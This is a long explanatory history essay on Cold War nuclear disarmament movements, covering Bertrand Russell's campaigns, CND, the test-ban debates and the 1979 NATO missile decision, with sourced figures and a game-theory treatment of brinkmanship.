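# Nuclear disarmament movements, from Bertrand Russell to Greenham Common, and their influence on arms control

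## What were the weapons and treaties that people argued about?

Nuclear disarmament movements are campaigns in which citizens press governments to limit or give up nuclear weapons. During the Cold War between the United States and the Soviet Union, they drew mass support twice, from about 1954 to 1963 and from about 1979 to 1987. The first wave began in response to test explosions in the Pacific. Its most famous figure was the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, and British campaigners founded the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) during it, in the winter of 1957–58. The second wave began in response to a plan to put several hundred new missiles in five European countries. It brought huge marches in Western Europe, a women's peace camp outside the air base at Greenham Common in southern England, and an American campaign for a "freeze", under which both superpowers would stop testing,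 producing and deploying nuclear weapons.

### The hydrogen bomb and its fallout

The bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945 worked by fission, in which a chain reaction splits the nuclei of uranium or plutonium atoms and releases their energy. In a hydrogen bomb, a fission explosion is only the trigger. Its X-rays compress a second stage filled with forms of hydrogen, which fuse into helium and give off neutrons that split more heavy atoms. A weapon built this way has no theoretical upper limit on its size, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2022). American scientists set off the first one in the Pacific on 1 November 1952. It had the force of 10.4 million tons of TNT (10.4 megatons), about 700 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

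The 1952 device ran on liquid hydrogen and was too bulky to use as a weapon. Its successor used a dry fuel, and Brookings' *Castle Bravo* describes it as the first hydrogen bomb that could be delivered to a target. The Americans tested it, under the name Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. They expected about 6 megatons and got 15. Because the bomb was so powerful and sat on an islet in a coral reef, it produced enormous quantities of fallout, the radioactive debris that a nuclear blast lifts into the air and that falls wherever the wind carries it. The Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb in 1961 that did far less radiological harm, because its fireball never touched the ground.

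The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), a collection of declassified documents, describes the effects of the fallout. American authorities evacuated 236 islanders, but not until two days after debris began falling on the worst-hit atolls. Fallout also reached a Japanese fishing boat with 23 men aboard, 14 miles outside the official danger area. Later research put the crew's exposure at 290 roentgens, while the American atomic energy agency allowed its own staff no more than 3.9. One of the crew died that September. At a press conference meant to reassure the public, the agency's chairman, Lewis Strauss, conceded that a hydrogen bomb could "take out a city".

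Until then, the danger of nuclear weapons had seemed to depend on somebody starting a war. Fallout from tests reached people in peacetime, including those in countries that had no nuclear weapons and no conflict with any country that did. It also gave protesters a much more modest demand than abolishing the bomb. They could ask for an end to open-air testing, which governments could accept without giving up any weapons.

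### Deterrence, and who it was supposed to protect

Governments justified the weapons by deterrence, the idea that a state will not attack if it expects ruinous retaliation. The threat has to be credible, so each side needs weapons that would survive a surprise attack. Oddly, this makes it dangerous to defend one's own cities against missiles, because the other side may think the defender plans to strike first and survive the retaliation. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) explains how the American–Soviet agreements of 1972 fitted this reasoning. One froze the number of long-range missile launchers on land and in submarines at rough parity. The other banned nationwide missile defences, which left both populations open to devastating retaliation.

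Defenders of deterrence argued that it prevented war between the superpowers, and that giving up nuclear weapons would make conventional wars more likely. Critics answered that deterrence had to work every time, and that a false alarm or an accident could trigger retaliation for an attack that had never happened.

Western Europe's defence rested on an American promise, made through NATO, to use nuclear weapons on its behalf if necessary. Sloan (1981) pointed out in *NATO Nuclear Forces*, a briefing for the US Congress, that keeping this promise might mean the destruction of American society. Europeans knew that even a conventional war could ruin their continent, so they tended to want the threat of immediate all-out nuclear war to deter war of any kind. American officials wanted alternatives to all-out war or defeat, so they looked for smaller, more usable nuclear options. To many Europeans,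 those options looked like a way to "decouple" them from the United States, because a nuclear war might start in Europe and stay there.

### Arms control is not disarmament

Arms control covers any agreement that limits, reduces or regulates weapons, whether or not the parties intend to abolish them. Nuclear disarmament means giving the weapons up, by one state or by all. The two can overlap, as when a treaty scraps one type of missile but leaves thousands of others. They can also conflict, because a government may sign an arms control treaty to protect its arsenal. When President Kennedy's administration asked the Senate to approve the test ban of 1963, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara argued that the treaty might even widen America's nuclear lead, since the Americans were better at the underground tests it still allowed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without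 nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, also contains a promise about disarmament, but Cameron stresses that it only requires the parties to "pursue" disarmament measures, not to conclude any.

So a campaigner and a defence minister could welcome the same treaty for opposite reasons, which matters when judging a movement's success.

Campaigners also disagreed about who should move first. Unilateralists wanted their own country to give up nuclear weapons without waiting for others, while supporters of negotiated disarmament wanted each side to give up weapons only in exchange for cuts by the other. Unilateralism made most sense in a country like Britain, which had a small arsenal compared with those of the superpowers and also hosted American weapons. A unilateralist could argue that the weapons gave little protection and made the country a target. The usual reply was that a government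 that disarms alone gives up the only thing it has to bargain with. The American freeze campaign instead wanted both superpowers to halt their nuclear buildup together.

### Three missiles

The argument of the 1980s was about intermediate-range missiles, land-based weapons that could cross Europe but not the Atlantic. The Soviet Union had kept such missiles for years. *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (Bohlen, Burns et al., 2012) describes the older models, the SS-4 and SS-5, as inaccurate, slow to fuel and mostly fixed in place, with one warhead each. They could still have devastated Western Europe, but the European public paid them little attention.

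The SS-20, which entered service in 1976, was a much better weapon. It had a range of 5,000 km and a mobile launcher that could fire from almost any place with a road, according to *RSD-10 Pioneer (SS-20)* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Because it used solid fuel, it could be launched at short notice. The most common version carried three 150-kiloton warheads, which could hit separate targets and were each at least ten times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. A British minister told Parliament that 729 SS-20 warheads faced west by November 1983 (Hansard, 1985).

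In a speech in late 1977, the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, warned that the superpowers were about to agree to equality in long-range weapons, which would make the Soviet lead in Europe matter more. Washington was less worried, since its long-range forces could already hit the targets that new missiles in Europe would cover. According to Bohlen and colleagues, it agreed to the missiles largely to calm its allies. Many who later marched against "American missiles" probably did not know that European governments had pressed for them.

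The United States had two missiles to offer, the Pershing II and the ground-launched cruise missile. The Pershing II was a ballistic missile, which a rocket launches into a high arc and which falls on its target at great speed. Its range was about 1,800 km, more than twice that of the Pershing IA already in West Germany, and CSIS's *Pershing 2* gives its typical miss distance as 30 metres. The cruise missile was a small pilotless jet. According to CSIS, it could fly 2,500 km at about 800 km an hour, so a flight to its full range would have taken about three hours. Its course was hard for defenders to track, which protected it. Both missiles moved by road, and in a crisis their crews would have driven them out of their bases and hidden them in the countryside.

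A missile fired from one superpower's homeland takes roughly half an hour to reach the other's, but the Pershing II cut that time drastically. In the CIA's *Answer on Pershing II* (1982), a confidential memorandum, the head of the agency's arms control staff estimated that Soviet stations on the Polish border would first detect the missile 8 to 10 minutes before impact, too late for the warning to be useful. Soviet commentators spoke of less than five minutes in all. Sources disagreed about whether the missile could reach Moscow. Sloan wrote that the planned version could not, while Bohlen and colleagues put its reach at the city's western edge. The Soviets knew that the manufacturer had once spoken of a 2,500 km range, which would have put Moscow within reach. The CIA memorandum adds that the Soviets complained publicly about range and speed partly to hide a deeper worry that so accurate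 a weapon could destroy their buried command posts.

### Why Europeans took fright

Western Europeans had lived for some twenty years under long-range missiles based in North America, in the Soviet interior and on submarines, without protesting in such numbers. American missiles able to reach Soviet soil had stood in Europe before, among them the Thor and Jupiter around 1960, but the United States had given up that class of weapon once it could reach the Soviet Union from its own territory. The new missiles would be kept at particular sites near European towns, where residents could go and see the fence.

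On 13 December 1979, the day after NATO's decision, a British minister told the House of Lords that Americans alone would operate the cruise missiles in Britain, with no "double key" that would let the British government physically block a launch. Lord Wigg replied that weapons outside British control added nothing to Britain's own deterrent and made the country more likely to be hit (Hansard, 1979).

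Other events fed the suspicion that Washington was planning to fight a nuclear war in Europe. Sloan lists President Carter's wavering over the neutron bomb, a weapon designed to kill by radiation, and a new American targeting doctrine in 1980. In October 1981 President Reagan spoke publicly about the possibility of a nuclear war limited to Europe. By then the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan and the SALT II treaty on long-range weapons had stalled in the Senate, so there was little sign that the superpowers were managing the arms race.

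NATO's planners drew the opposite conclusion, that the missiles tied America more closely to Europe. They reasoned that because the missiles could hit Soviet territory, firing one would invite retaliation against the United States itself, and both superpowers would know in advance that a war in Europe could not stay there. Sloan thought the missiles answered the SS-20 mainly as a political symbol, and that it was misleading to call them a military answer.

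The CIA memorandum gives NATO's argument some support. It said that a Soviet planner could no longer expect the nuclear damage to be confined to NATO and Eastern Europe. But it also said that the Soviets might see the Pershing II as part of a plan for a crippling first strike, and a government that fears a first strike has a reason to fire early. The missiles could plausibly make a deliberate war less likely and an accidental one more likely. Much of the argument between the movement and the governments was about which of those to fear more.

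### The dual-track decision

NATO's foreign and defence ministers made the two-track decision in Brussels on 12 December 1979. The United States would deploy 108 Pershing II and 464 cruise missiles, 572 in all, with one warhead each, and would offer the Soviet Union talks on equal and verifiable limits for such missiles on both sides. NATO (1979) also promised to withdraw 1,000 older American warheads from Europe and to fit the 572 new ones within the reduced total, so the number of warheads there was due to fall. NATO would review how many missiles it needed once the talks had produced results. In November 1981 Reagan turned the offer into what became known as the zero option, under which the United States would deploy no new missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped all of its own.

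West Germany had refused to be the only host. Britain was to take 160 of the cruise missiles, Italy 112, West Germany 96 and Belgium 48, according to the British defence secretary's figures in Hansard (1980). The other 48 were meant for the Netherlands, whose government had put off its decision, and Belgium's share still needed confirmation. All 108 Pershing IIs were to go to West Germany. The first missiles were due in 1983, so opponents knew the planned host countries almost four years ahead, and officials had said that the final number could change.

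### Two waves and five dates

| Period | Protest | Agreements |
|---|---|---|
| 1954–1963 | First wave, after the Bravo test | 1963: Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground |
| 1964–1978 | Little mass protest against nuclear weapons | 1968: Non-Proliferation Treaty. 1972: limits on long-range missile launchers and on missile defences |
| 1979–1987 | Second wave, against the new missiles in Europe and for a freeze in America | 1987: INF Treaty, which eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km |
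| After 1987 | No mass wave | 1991: START I, the first treaty to reduce the superpowers' long-range weapons |

Each wave of protest ended in the year of a treaty that met part of its demands, but the timing does not prove that the protest produced the treaty. The crises over Berlin and Cuba in the early 1960s, and later the SS-20 and Afghanistan, may have frightened citizens into protesting and, separately, leaders into negotiating. Sloan observed that the first movement turned to the Vietnam War in the 1960s and then almost vanished as relations improved and arms talks began, which suggests that agreements can end protests as well as result from them. Hardly anyone was marching for the treaties of 1968 and 1972 when they were signed. Cameron explains those two treaties, and the test ban, mainly by the superpowers' shared interest in keeping other countries, especially West Germany, from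 upsetting the balance between them.

Protest may still have contributed, because an outcry can put a demand on the agenda years before leaders find their own reasons to meet it. The National Security Archive links the outcry over the Bravo test to the 1963 treaty. *66 years ago*, published by Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the bomb, also lists that outcry among the treaty's contributing causes.

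The movements' influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the protests, which nobody can measure directly. The best substitutes are records of what leaders said in private when they changed course, and comparisons between places or moments where protest was strong and where it was weak. Even the private records need some care, since officials seldom like to admit that protest influenced them, and campaigners have an incentive to believe that it did.

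## What did Bertrand Russell do about nuclear weapons, and did it change anything?

Bertrand Russell (1872–1970) made his name in mathematical logic and went to prison in 1918 after writing against the First World War. He was 73 when the Americans bombed Hiroshima, and nuclear weapons became his main political cause for the rest of his life. His first proposal was that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war. He also broadcast about nuclear weapons, collected scientists' signatures, wrote to heads of government and, at 89, went back to prison.

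### The ultimatum

In November 1945 Russell told the House of Lords to expect cheaper and more destructive atomic bombs, then a fusion bomb, and a Soviet bomb "within a few years". Lackey (1984), in *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy*, contrasts his Soviet prediction with a widely accepted American forecast that the Soviets would have no bomb before 1965, if ever. Russell thought that two hostile powers with such weapons would sooner or later use them on each other, and that only a world authority with overwhelming force could prevent this. He thought the United States had a few years, while it alone had the bomb, to force the creation of such an authority.

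He had already set out a plan in the magazine *Cavalcade* that October. The Western powers would form a confederation and press the Soviet Union to join. If it still refused after being given time to consider, he wrote, the conditions for a justifiable war would exist, and "a casus belli would not be difficult to find". He later tied the threat to the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviets rejected. In December 1947 he suggested that an alliance could tell Russia, "if you will not join us we shall go to war with you", though he was inclined to think Russia would give way.

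Part of his motive was fear for Western Europe. A press report of October 1947 in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, describes what he told an audience in Amsterdam. If war came after the Soviets had a store of bombs, he said, Soviet troops would occupy the western part of the Continent, the Americans would bomb it, and the Soviets would bomb Britain.

Russell's tone hardened in 1948, after the Communist takeover in Czechoslovakia. In May he wrote to Walter Marseille, an American psychiatrist, that war would be worthwhile even if Western Europe lost its civilisation for centuries. "Communism must be wiped out, and world government must be established," he wrote, and he did not think the Russians would yield without war. In November, at Westminster School in London, someone asked him about Britain's chances in another war. He said if "the present aggressive Russian policy" continued,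 there were three alternatives: war before the Russians had the bomb, war afterwards, or submission. He dismissed submission as unthinkable and said the choice between the other two seemed clear to him. Newspapers reported that he had called for an attack, which he denied within about a week.

Scholars still disagree about what Russell was recommending. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, distinguishes between a plain call for war, an ultimatum its author expects to work, and an ultimatum its author expects to fail. On this reading, Russell's public position from 1945 to 1947 was an ultimatum he expected to work, and only the Marseille letter recommended one he expected to fail. Perkins finds no plain call for war. Russell did write to a friend in September 1945 that an American war on Russia was the one thing that could save the world, but he called it "a thing which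 I should not dream of advocating".

Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, rejects the label "preventive war". He compares Russell to a police officer who mentions the death penalty to get a confession, not to a prosecutor who asks the court to impose it. Perkins replied that the label hardly mattered so long as people understood the condition. Lackey thinks the condition counts for little, because the ultimatum demanded that the Soviet Union surrender its sovereignty. Perkins answers that Moscow would have lost only the right to arm and make war, and could have kept its socialism. The future chancellor Nigel Lawson, who was in the school audience, remembered Russell arguing straightforwardly for striking first. When the editor of Russell's letters pointed out that the argument was conditional, Lawson replied that Russell had expected the condition to come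 true.

Perkins's account of what Russell said in public fits the texts better. But anyone who recommends a nuclear threat accepts some chance of having to carry it out, as Russell admitted on the BBC in 1959: "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called."

He was also badly wrong about the facts. Lackey puts the American stockpile at nine bombs in 1946, thirteen in 1947 and no more than fifty in 1948. In exercises in 1947, nearly half of the strategic bomber force failed to take off, and in a mock night raid on Dayton, Ohio, the following year, no bomber completed its mission as planned. An attack would have killed a great many Russians and probably left the Red Army in control of Western Europe, the outcome Russell most wanted to avoid. The size of the stockpile was a closely kept secret, but Russell could have allowed for not knowing it. Blitz also faults him for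 never answering the American diplomat George Kennan, who had warned in 1947 that threats could push the Kremlin into a position where it could not yield for reasons of prestige, even if yielding was sensible.

Russell's later accounts of his position were inconsistent. In 1951 he admitted he had once hoped that threats might persuade the Russians to accept the Baruch Plan. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention". Marseille published the 1948 letter in 1954. When the BBC's John Freeman asked Russell in 1959 whether he had advocated preventive war, he replied, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it." He said he had denied it in 1953 because he had completely forgotten his old view. Perkins finds this hard to believe, given the 1951 admission, and suspects that Russell was drawing attention away from the harshness of the Marseille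 letter. Blitz thinks Russell had grown tired of the question and conceded more than he needed to.

None of it changed policy. The American government's main strategy document of 1950, NSC-68, rejected a surprise attack on the Soviet Union as repugnant to many Americans. Russell did lose some friends on the left over the episode. According to Bone's *Two Letters Preventive War 1950–51*, the Cambridge University Labour Club, of which Russell was president, voted 28 to 8 in November 1950 to condemn his recent statements.

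### The Manifesto and Pugwash

The first Soviet test, in August 1949, ended the monopoly on which the ultimatum depended. Russell came to support disarmament only gradually. Blitz notes that he supported developing the hydrogen bomb as a deterrent until tests revealed what it could do. The Bravo explosion of March 1954 and its fallout seem to have changed his mind. The Spectator (1996) discusses this change alongside a speech of March 1955 in which Winston Churchill said that the atomic bomb, for all its terrors, had not carried mankind beyond "the scope of human control", but that the hydrogen bomb was different.

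On 23 December 1954 Russell gave a BBC radio talk, "Man's Peril", in which he asked listeners to think of themselves as members of a species that might not survive. Its best-known line was "remember your humanity, and forget the rest". Early in 1955 he proposed to Albert Einstein that a few eminent scientists sign a similar statement.

Russell and Einstein had fallen out over policy in 1947. Einstein had wanted to invite the Soviets into a world government and, if they refused, to start without them but let them join later. Blitz attributes the two men's renewed cooperation to a shared belief that war is almost always wrong but that an extreme enemy can justify an exception. Once both superpowers were building hydrogen bombs, Russell and Einstein no longer had to agree about how to deal with Moscow.

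Russell wanted signatories whom neither side could dismiss, so he approached scientists with a range of political views, nearly all of them Nobel laureates. The eleven signatories included Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French physicist and prominent Communist, Leopold Infeld, who worked in Communist Poland, and several Americans. As Bone shows in *Russell and the Communist-Aligned Peace Movement in the Mid-1950s*, Russell remained uneasy about campaigning beside Western Communists and disliked pro-Soviet peace propaganda. But Moscow would have ignored a statement signed only by anti-Communists, just as Washington would have ignored one signed mainly by Communists. Einstein signed in April, a few days before his death.

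Russell released the statement, later known as the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, in London on 9 July 1955. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had left the wartime atomic bomb project on moral grounds, chaired the press conference. The organisers had booked a small room but moved to the largest one in the building.

The Manifesto mainly urged governments to acknowledge publicly that a world war could not further their purposes, and to settle their disputes peacefully. It argued that an agreement to give up hydrogen bombs would not survive the outbreak of war, because each side would start making them again. It still welcomed such an agreement as a first step that would reduce tension and the fear of sudden attack, but it did not ask any country to disarm alone.

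The Russell-Einstein Manifesto also called for scientists to meet and assess the danger. India offered to host a conference, but the Suez crisis of 1956 prevented it. The shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis offered to pay for one in Monaco, but the organisers declined. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-born industrialist, finally paid for a meeting in July 1957 at his birthplace, the fishing village of Pugwash in Nova Scotia. It grew into a long series of conferences where Soviet and Western scientists, some with access to their governments, could talk privately about weapons. Of everything Russell did about nuclear weapons, these conferences are the least likely to have happened without him, though Rotblat did much of the work that kept them going.

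### The game of chicken

Russell became the first president of CND, and in 1959 he published *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare*. The book called for an end to nuclear tests, a demilitarised zone in Central Europe, an international committee of reconciliation and British unilateral disarmament. Its most lasting contribution was an analogy for "brinkmanship", the practice, associated with the American secretary of state John Foster Dulles, of taking a crisis to the edge of war so that the other side backs down. Russell compared it to a game called "Chicken!", in which two drivers race towards each other along the middle of a road and the first to swerve is disgraced.

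Lackey searched the period's leading works on nuclear strategy and found no earlier use of the comparison. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, soon wrote it as a table. In the illustrative numbers below, the first in each pair is the result for the West and the second is for the East.

| | East swerves | East holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| West swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
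| West holds firm | 1, −1 | −100, −100 |

The West does best by holding firm if it is sure that the East will swerve, and by swerving if it is sure that the East will hold firm. If it is unsure, its best choice depends on *p*, the chance that the East holds firm. Holding firm is worth (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−100), or 1 − 101*p*, and swerving is worth −*p*, so holding firm is better only if *p* is below one in a hundred.

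This explains why brinkmanship tempts sensible people. If the West can convince the East that there is more than a one per cent chance that the West will drive straight on, the East's best choice is to swerve. A reputation for slight recklessness is therefore valuable, and a driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window should win. But the East can reason in the same way, and if both drivers throw out their steering wheels, they will collide.

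"Both are to blame for playing such an incredibly dangerous game," Russell wrote. He thought the game must end badly for two reasons. First, it would be played repeatedly. If each crisis carried a 2 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be 0.98 to the power of 35, or about 49 per cent. Second, leaders would come to dread humiliation more than annihilation. In the table, this means changing the −1 for swerving alone to something like −101. Holding firm is then the better choice whatever the other side does, so neither side swerves. Kennan's warning about prestige was essentially the same. Russell's own ultimatum of the 1940s had been a plan to hold firm in the belief that Stalin would swerve.

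The analogy is a good argument against brinkmanship and for agreements under which both sides back down together, but a much weaker one for unilateral disarmament. A driver who always swerves lets the other win every time, and Lackey points out that players of the game gain by exploiting an opponent's reasonableness.

Deterrence theorists drew other conclusions from the analogy. Herman Kahn, an American strategist who credited Russell with the story in 1960, later treated escalation as a "competition in risk-taking" that a government could learn to manage. A hostile review in The New York Review of Books identified his premise as the claim that a very bad peace could be worse than many wars, even some nuclear ones. If that premise is right, the −1 in the table is far too mild, because a country that disarms alone may face something much worse than embarrassment.

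Another objection was that Russell had used the wrong game to describe the nuclear standoff. If both sides have weapons that can survive a surprise attack, neither gains by striking first, and a crisis is less likely to escalate. The United States was building the first missile submarines for this purpose in the year Russell's book came out. Lackey, who is sympathetic to disarmament, thinks the book's greatest weakness is that it doesn't analyze mutual deterrence. This objection also weakens the argument from repetition, which assumes that the risk in each crisis stays about the same. If the risk keeps falling fast enough, the chance of surviving indefinitely need not shrink to zero.

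Russell could reply that even a very bad −1 was better than −100. Blitz notes that by the late 1950s he did consider submission to the Soviet Union preferable to nuclear war, while insisting that disarmament offered a way to avoid both. Lackey finds another reply in a 1915 essay, in which Russell argued that an invader would gain little from a population trained to refuse cooperation. A country without nuclear weapons could also keep conventional forces to make conquest difficult. How convincing one finds this probably depends on how one thinks Stalin's successors would have behaved, which the table does not show.

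Russell asked Britain to disarm alone, but the game of chicken was mainly between the United States and the Soviet Union, and it would have gone on much as before if Britain had given up its bombs. Supporters of the British bomb could answer that it was insurance in case an American president refused to risk New York for London. That disagreement depends on how far Britain could trust the United States, which has little to do with the game of chicken.

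### The Committee of 100

CND's leaders wanted to persuade the public, and above all the Labour Party, by lawful means such as the Easter marches between London and the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston. Canon John Collins, the chairman, opposed breaking the law. In 1960 a young American activist, Ralph Schoenman, proposed mass civil disobedience to Russell, with a hundred public sponsors. Russell resigned as CND's president, and the Committee of 100 held its launch meeting in London on 22 October. Personal dislike between Russell and Collins made the split worse.

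Russell gave his reasons in the *New Statesman* in February 1961. He argued that newspapers were losing interest in CND, so protesters needed to do things that the press was sure to report. He also thought that if everyone who opposed the policy joined in, they "could render government folly impossible". These are different theories of how protest works. Making a country ungovernable takes far more people than getting publicity, which needs only a few thousand and a famous name. Among his colleagues, the committed pacifists saw direct action as practice for a non-violent society, and the anarchists hoped for something like an insurrection.

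The committee would hold a sit-down only if at least 2,000 people had pledged to take part. The first, outside the Ministry of Defence on 18 February 1961, drew between 1,000 and 6,000 people, and to the organisers' surprise the police arrested nobody. In April they arrested 826 people in Parliament Square. Before a larger demonstration planned for 17 September, a court used a law of 1361 to demand that committee members promise good behaviour for a year. Russell and 31 others refused and went to prison. He served a week in the hospital at Brixton prison. Some 12,000 to 15,000 people came to central London anyway, and the police made 1,314 arrests.

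The campaign had peaked by December, when the committee tried to send demonstrators onto the runways of several air bases. The authorities put 3,000 military and civilian police at one of them, Wethersfield in Essex, and made about 850 arrests around the country. They also charged six organisers under the Official Secrets Act. Five were jailed for eighteen months and the sixth for a year. Russell said he was equally responsible, but the government declined to prosecute him.

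The committee hoped to fill the jails until the state gave way, but the government found that it could imprison a few organisers, ignore most of the others and wait. By 1962 half of the original hundred sponsors had resigned, and Russell left in 1963. Research at the time found that public support for unilateralism fell during the committee's most active period. The sit-downs were probably not the only cause, since the Berlin Wall went up and the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in the same months, but there is no sign that civil disobedience won the public over.

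### The telegrams of October 1962

On 22 October 1962 President Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba, where the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles. The crisis was the closest the Cold War came to Russell's image of two cars driving at each other. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in *We haven't got but one more day*, still analyse it as a game of chicken in which both sides practise brinkmanship over time.

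On 3 September 1962, before the Cuban missile crisis began, Russell issued a statement asking the United States to promise not to invade Cuba and the Soviet Union to promise not to arm it. The press ignored him, though the eventual settlement was similar. On 23 October, he sent five telegrams about the crisis. The one to Kennedy began, "Your action desperate. Threat to human survival. No conceivable justification." The one to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was much politer and asked him not to let the Americans provoke him.

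Khrushchev answered the next day in a long public letter, promising to take no "reckless decisions" and suggesting a top-level meeting. Time's *Great Britain Billets Doux from Bertie*, a report from that autumn, called this Khrushchev's first reaction to the blockade. He had used Russell this way before. When Russell published an open letter to both superpower leaders in 1957, Khrushchev replied immediately, while President Eisenhower waited two months and had Dulles reply. In 1962, Kennedy told Russell to direct his attention to "the burglars rather than to those who caught the burglars".

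Seckel's *Russell and the Cuban missile crisis* (1984) makes the fullest case that the telegrams mattered. In Washington on the night of 24 October, the diplomat Averell Harriman cited Khrushchev's reply to Russell as evidence that he wanted a way out, and urged the White House to give him one. Khrushchev mentioned Russell in a private letter to Kennedy two days later. U Thant, the acting UN secretary-general, wrote in his memoirs that Khrushchev's positive answer to his own appeal was "at least in part" due to Russell's pleading. Russell's biographer Ronald Clark, however, saw no evidence that Russell affected the course of events.

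Some of Seckel's claims are poorly supported. He believes that Khrushchev got the idea of trading the missiles in Cuba for American missiles in Turkey from Russell. But in the cable he quotes, dated 26 October, Russell suggested that the Soviets might abandon the Warsaw Pact, their military alliance, and then ask for a matching gesture in Turkey, Iran, West Germany and Britain, rather than a missile swap. The American columnist Walter Lippmann had proposed the swap in print the day before. Kennedy rejected the trade in public but privately promised to remove the missiles from Turkey, which became known only later. On 28 October Russell advised Khrushchev to dismantle the bases, and Khrushchev announced the same day that he would. A decision of that size was surely well advanced before the cable arrived, although Clark remarked that in Russell's book about the crisis, *Unarmed Victory*, the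 end seems to follow the cable "as effect follows cause". The reply of 24 October is also weaker evidence of Russell's influence than it seems, because Harriman noted that Soviet ships were already slowing down and changing course that afternoon.

Seckel is more persuasive about saving face. In the game of chicken, a driver hesitates to swerve because he fears contempt, so anyone who can reduce that contempt makes swerving easier. Russell was a Nobel laureate from a NATO country who condemned the blockade and publicly praised Khrushchev for backing away. The Bertrand Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 131022* (2015) lists the telegram of 24 October congratulating Khrushchev on his "courageous stand for sanity". It is in Russell's handwriting, apart from two additions by Schoenman, whom people often suspected of writing for him.

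Khrushchev had other ways to retreat with dignity, since he could answer U Thant and was already writing to Kennedy directly. Russell probably gave him a convenient way to signal moderation a little earlier and more publicly than he otherwise would have, but the crisis would probably have ended in much the same way without Russell. Russell had no visible effect on Kennedy except to irritate him. Russell later agreed that the bluntness of his first telegram had made it unlikely to "cut much ice".

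### The Foundation

In 1963 Russell set up the Bertrand Russell Peace Foundation, through which he corresponded with heads of state. His attention soon shifted to the Vietnam War. He came to regard the United States as the main obstacle to peace and organised an international tribunal to examine American war crimes. Lackey declines to assess the writings of these years because it is hard to tell which Russell wrote and which Schoenman or others drafted.

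Russell died in February 1970, when mass protest against nuclear weapons had almost disappeared. The Foundation's publishing house keeps his *Unarmed Victory* in print and claims in its description of the book that Khrushchev "acted as Russell had suggested that he should". In April 1980, four months after NATO decided to bring new missiles to Europe, the Foundation helped the historian E. P. Thompson and others launch an appeal for a continent free of nuclear weapons, from Poland to Portugal.

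## Did the protests of the 1950s and early 1960s bring about the test ban?

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 is the only treaty that might be credited to the first wave of protest. Protest seems to have mattered most in 1958, when the United States suspended its tests and its officials wrote privately that hostile opinion was a main reason. The treaty also required Khrushchev to change his mind, and Western marchers had little influence over him.

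### How fallout became a public issue

The Bravo test of March 1954 first made fallout a household worry in Japan. Debris from the test fell on a fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and its tuna had already gone to market when doctors recognised the crew's radiation sickness. Housewives in the Suginami district of Tokyo started a petition against hydrogen bombs, and by August 1955 more than 30 million people, about a third of the population, had signed it.

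The alarm was reasonable. In *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, Burr and Montford (2003) published an American military analysis from May 1954, which concluded that a 15-megaton explosion made about 5,000 square miles hazardous to human life. They also count 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958.

Elsewhere the main worry was strontium-90, a fission product with a half-life of about 29 years. It falls on pasture, cows eat the grass, and children drink the milk. Because the body treats strontium like calcium, some of it ends up in their bones and teeth, where it keeps irradiating the surrounding tissue. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) reports that by 1959 strontium-90 was turning up in American wheat and milk, and the *Saturday Evening Post* was running articles on "the silent killer".

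In St Louis, a citizens' committee that included the biologist Barry Commoner began asking parents in late 1958 to send in their children's milk teeth. Milk teeth form before birth and in the months after it, so their strontium content shows how much was in the diet at that time. The committee eventually collected about 300,000 teeth. Its first results, in 1961, showed that strontium-90 had risen steadily in children born in the early 1950s. The survey was also politically clever, because every family that sent in a tooth had a reason to want the results.

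In January 1958 the chemist and Nobel laureate Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition for an international agreement to end nuclear testing. More than 9,000 scientists from over forty countries had signed it.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American tests, denied that they harmed anyone's health, though its internal studies raised doubts about strontium in food. Much of the dispute was about very small doses. If risk is proportional to dose even at these levels, a dose might give each person a one-in-100,000 chance of fatal cancer, which is too small for anyone to notice but would mean 1,800 deaths in a country of 180 million. The two sides could therefore use the same figures, with one calling the danger to each person negligible and the other calling the total appalling. Scientists still disagree about the risk from low doses. Burr and Montford cite a tentative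 2001 US government finding that fallout from the 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

### The campaigns in Britain and America

Britain tested its first hydrogen bombs in 1957. That November the writer J. B. Priestley argued in the *New Statesman* that the country, having shown it had the weapon, should give it up. The response to his article led to the founding of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), and 5,000 people came to its first public meeting in London on 17 February 1958. That Easter a small pacifist group led the first march, 52 miles from London to Aldermaston. CND then took over the march and reversed the route, so that it ended in Trafalgar Square. About 60,000 people took part in 1959, and 150,000 in each of 1961 and 1962.

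CND's founders expected Labour to win the 1959 election and hoped to convert the party to unilateralism beforehand, but Labour lost. In October 1960 the party conference voted for unilateral disarmament against the wishes of its leader, Hugh Gaitskell, who promised to "fight, fight and fight again" to reverse the decision. Trade unions cast most of the votes at Labour conferences, each in a single block, so Gaitskell's supporters needed to win back only a few large unions. They did, and the 1961 conference overturned the vote. Labour was in opposition, so even a lasting conference victory could not have disarmed Britain until the party won an election.

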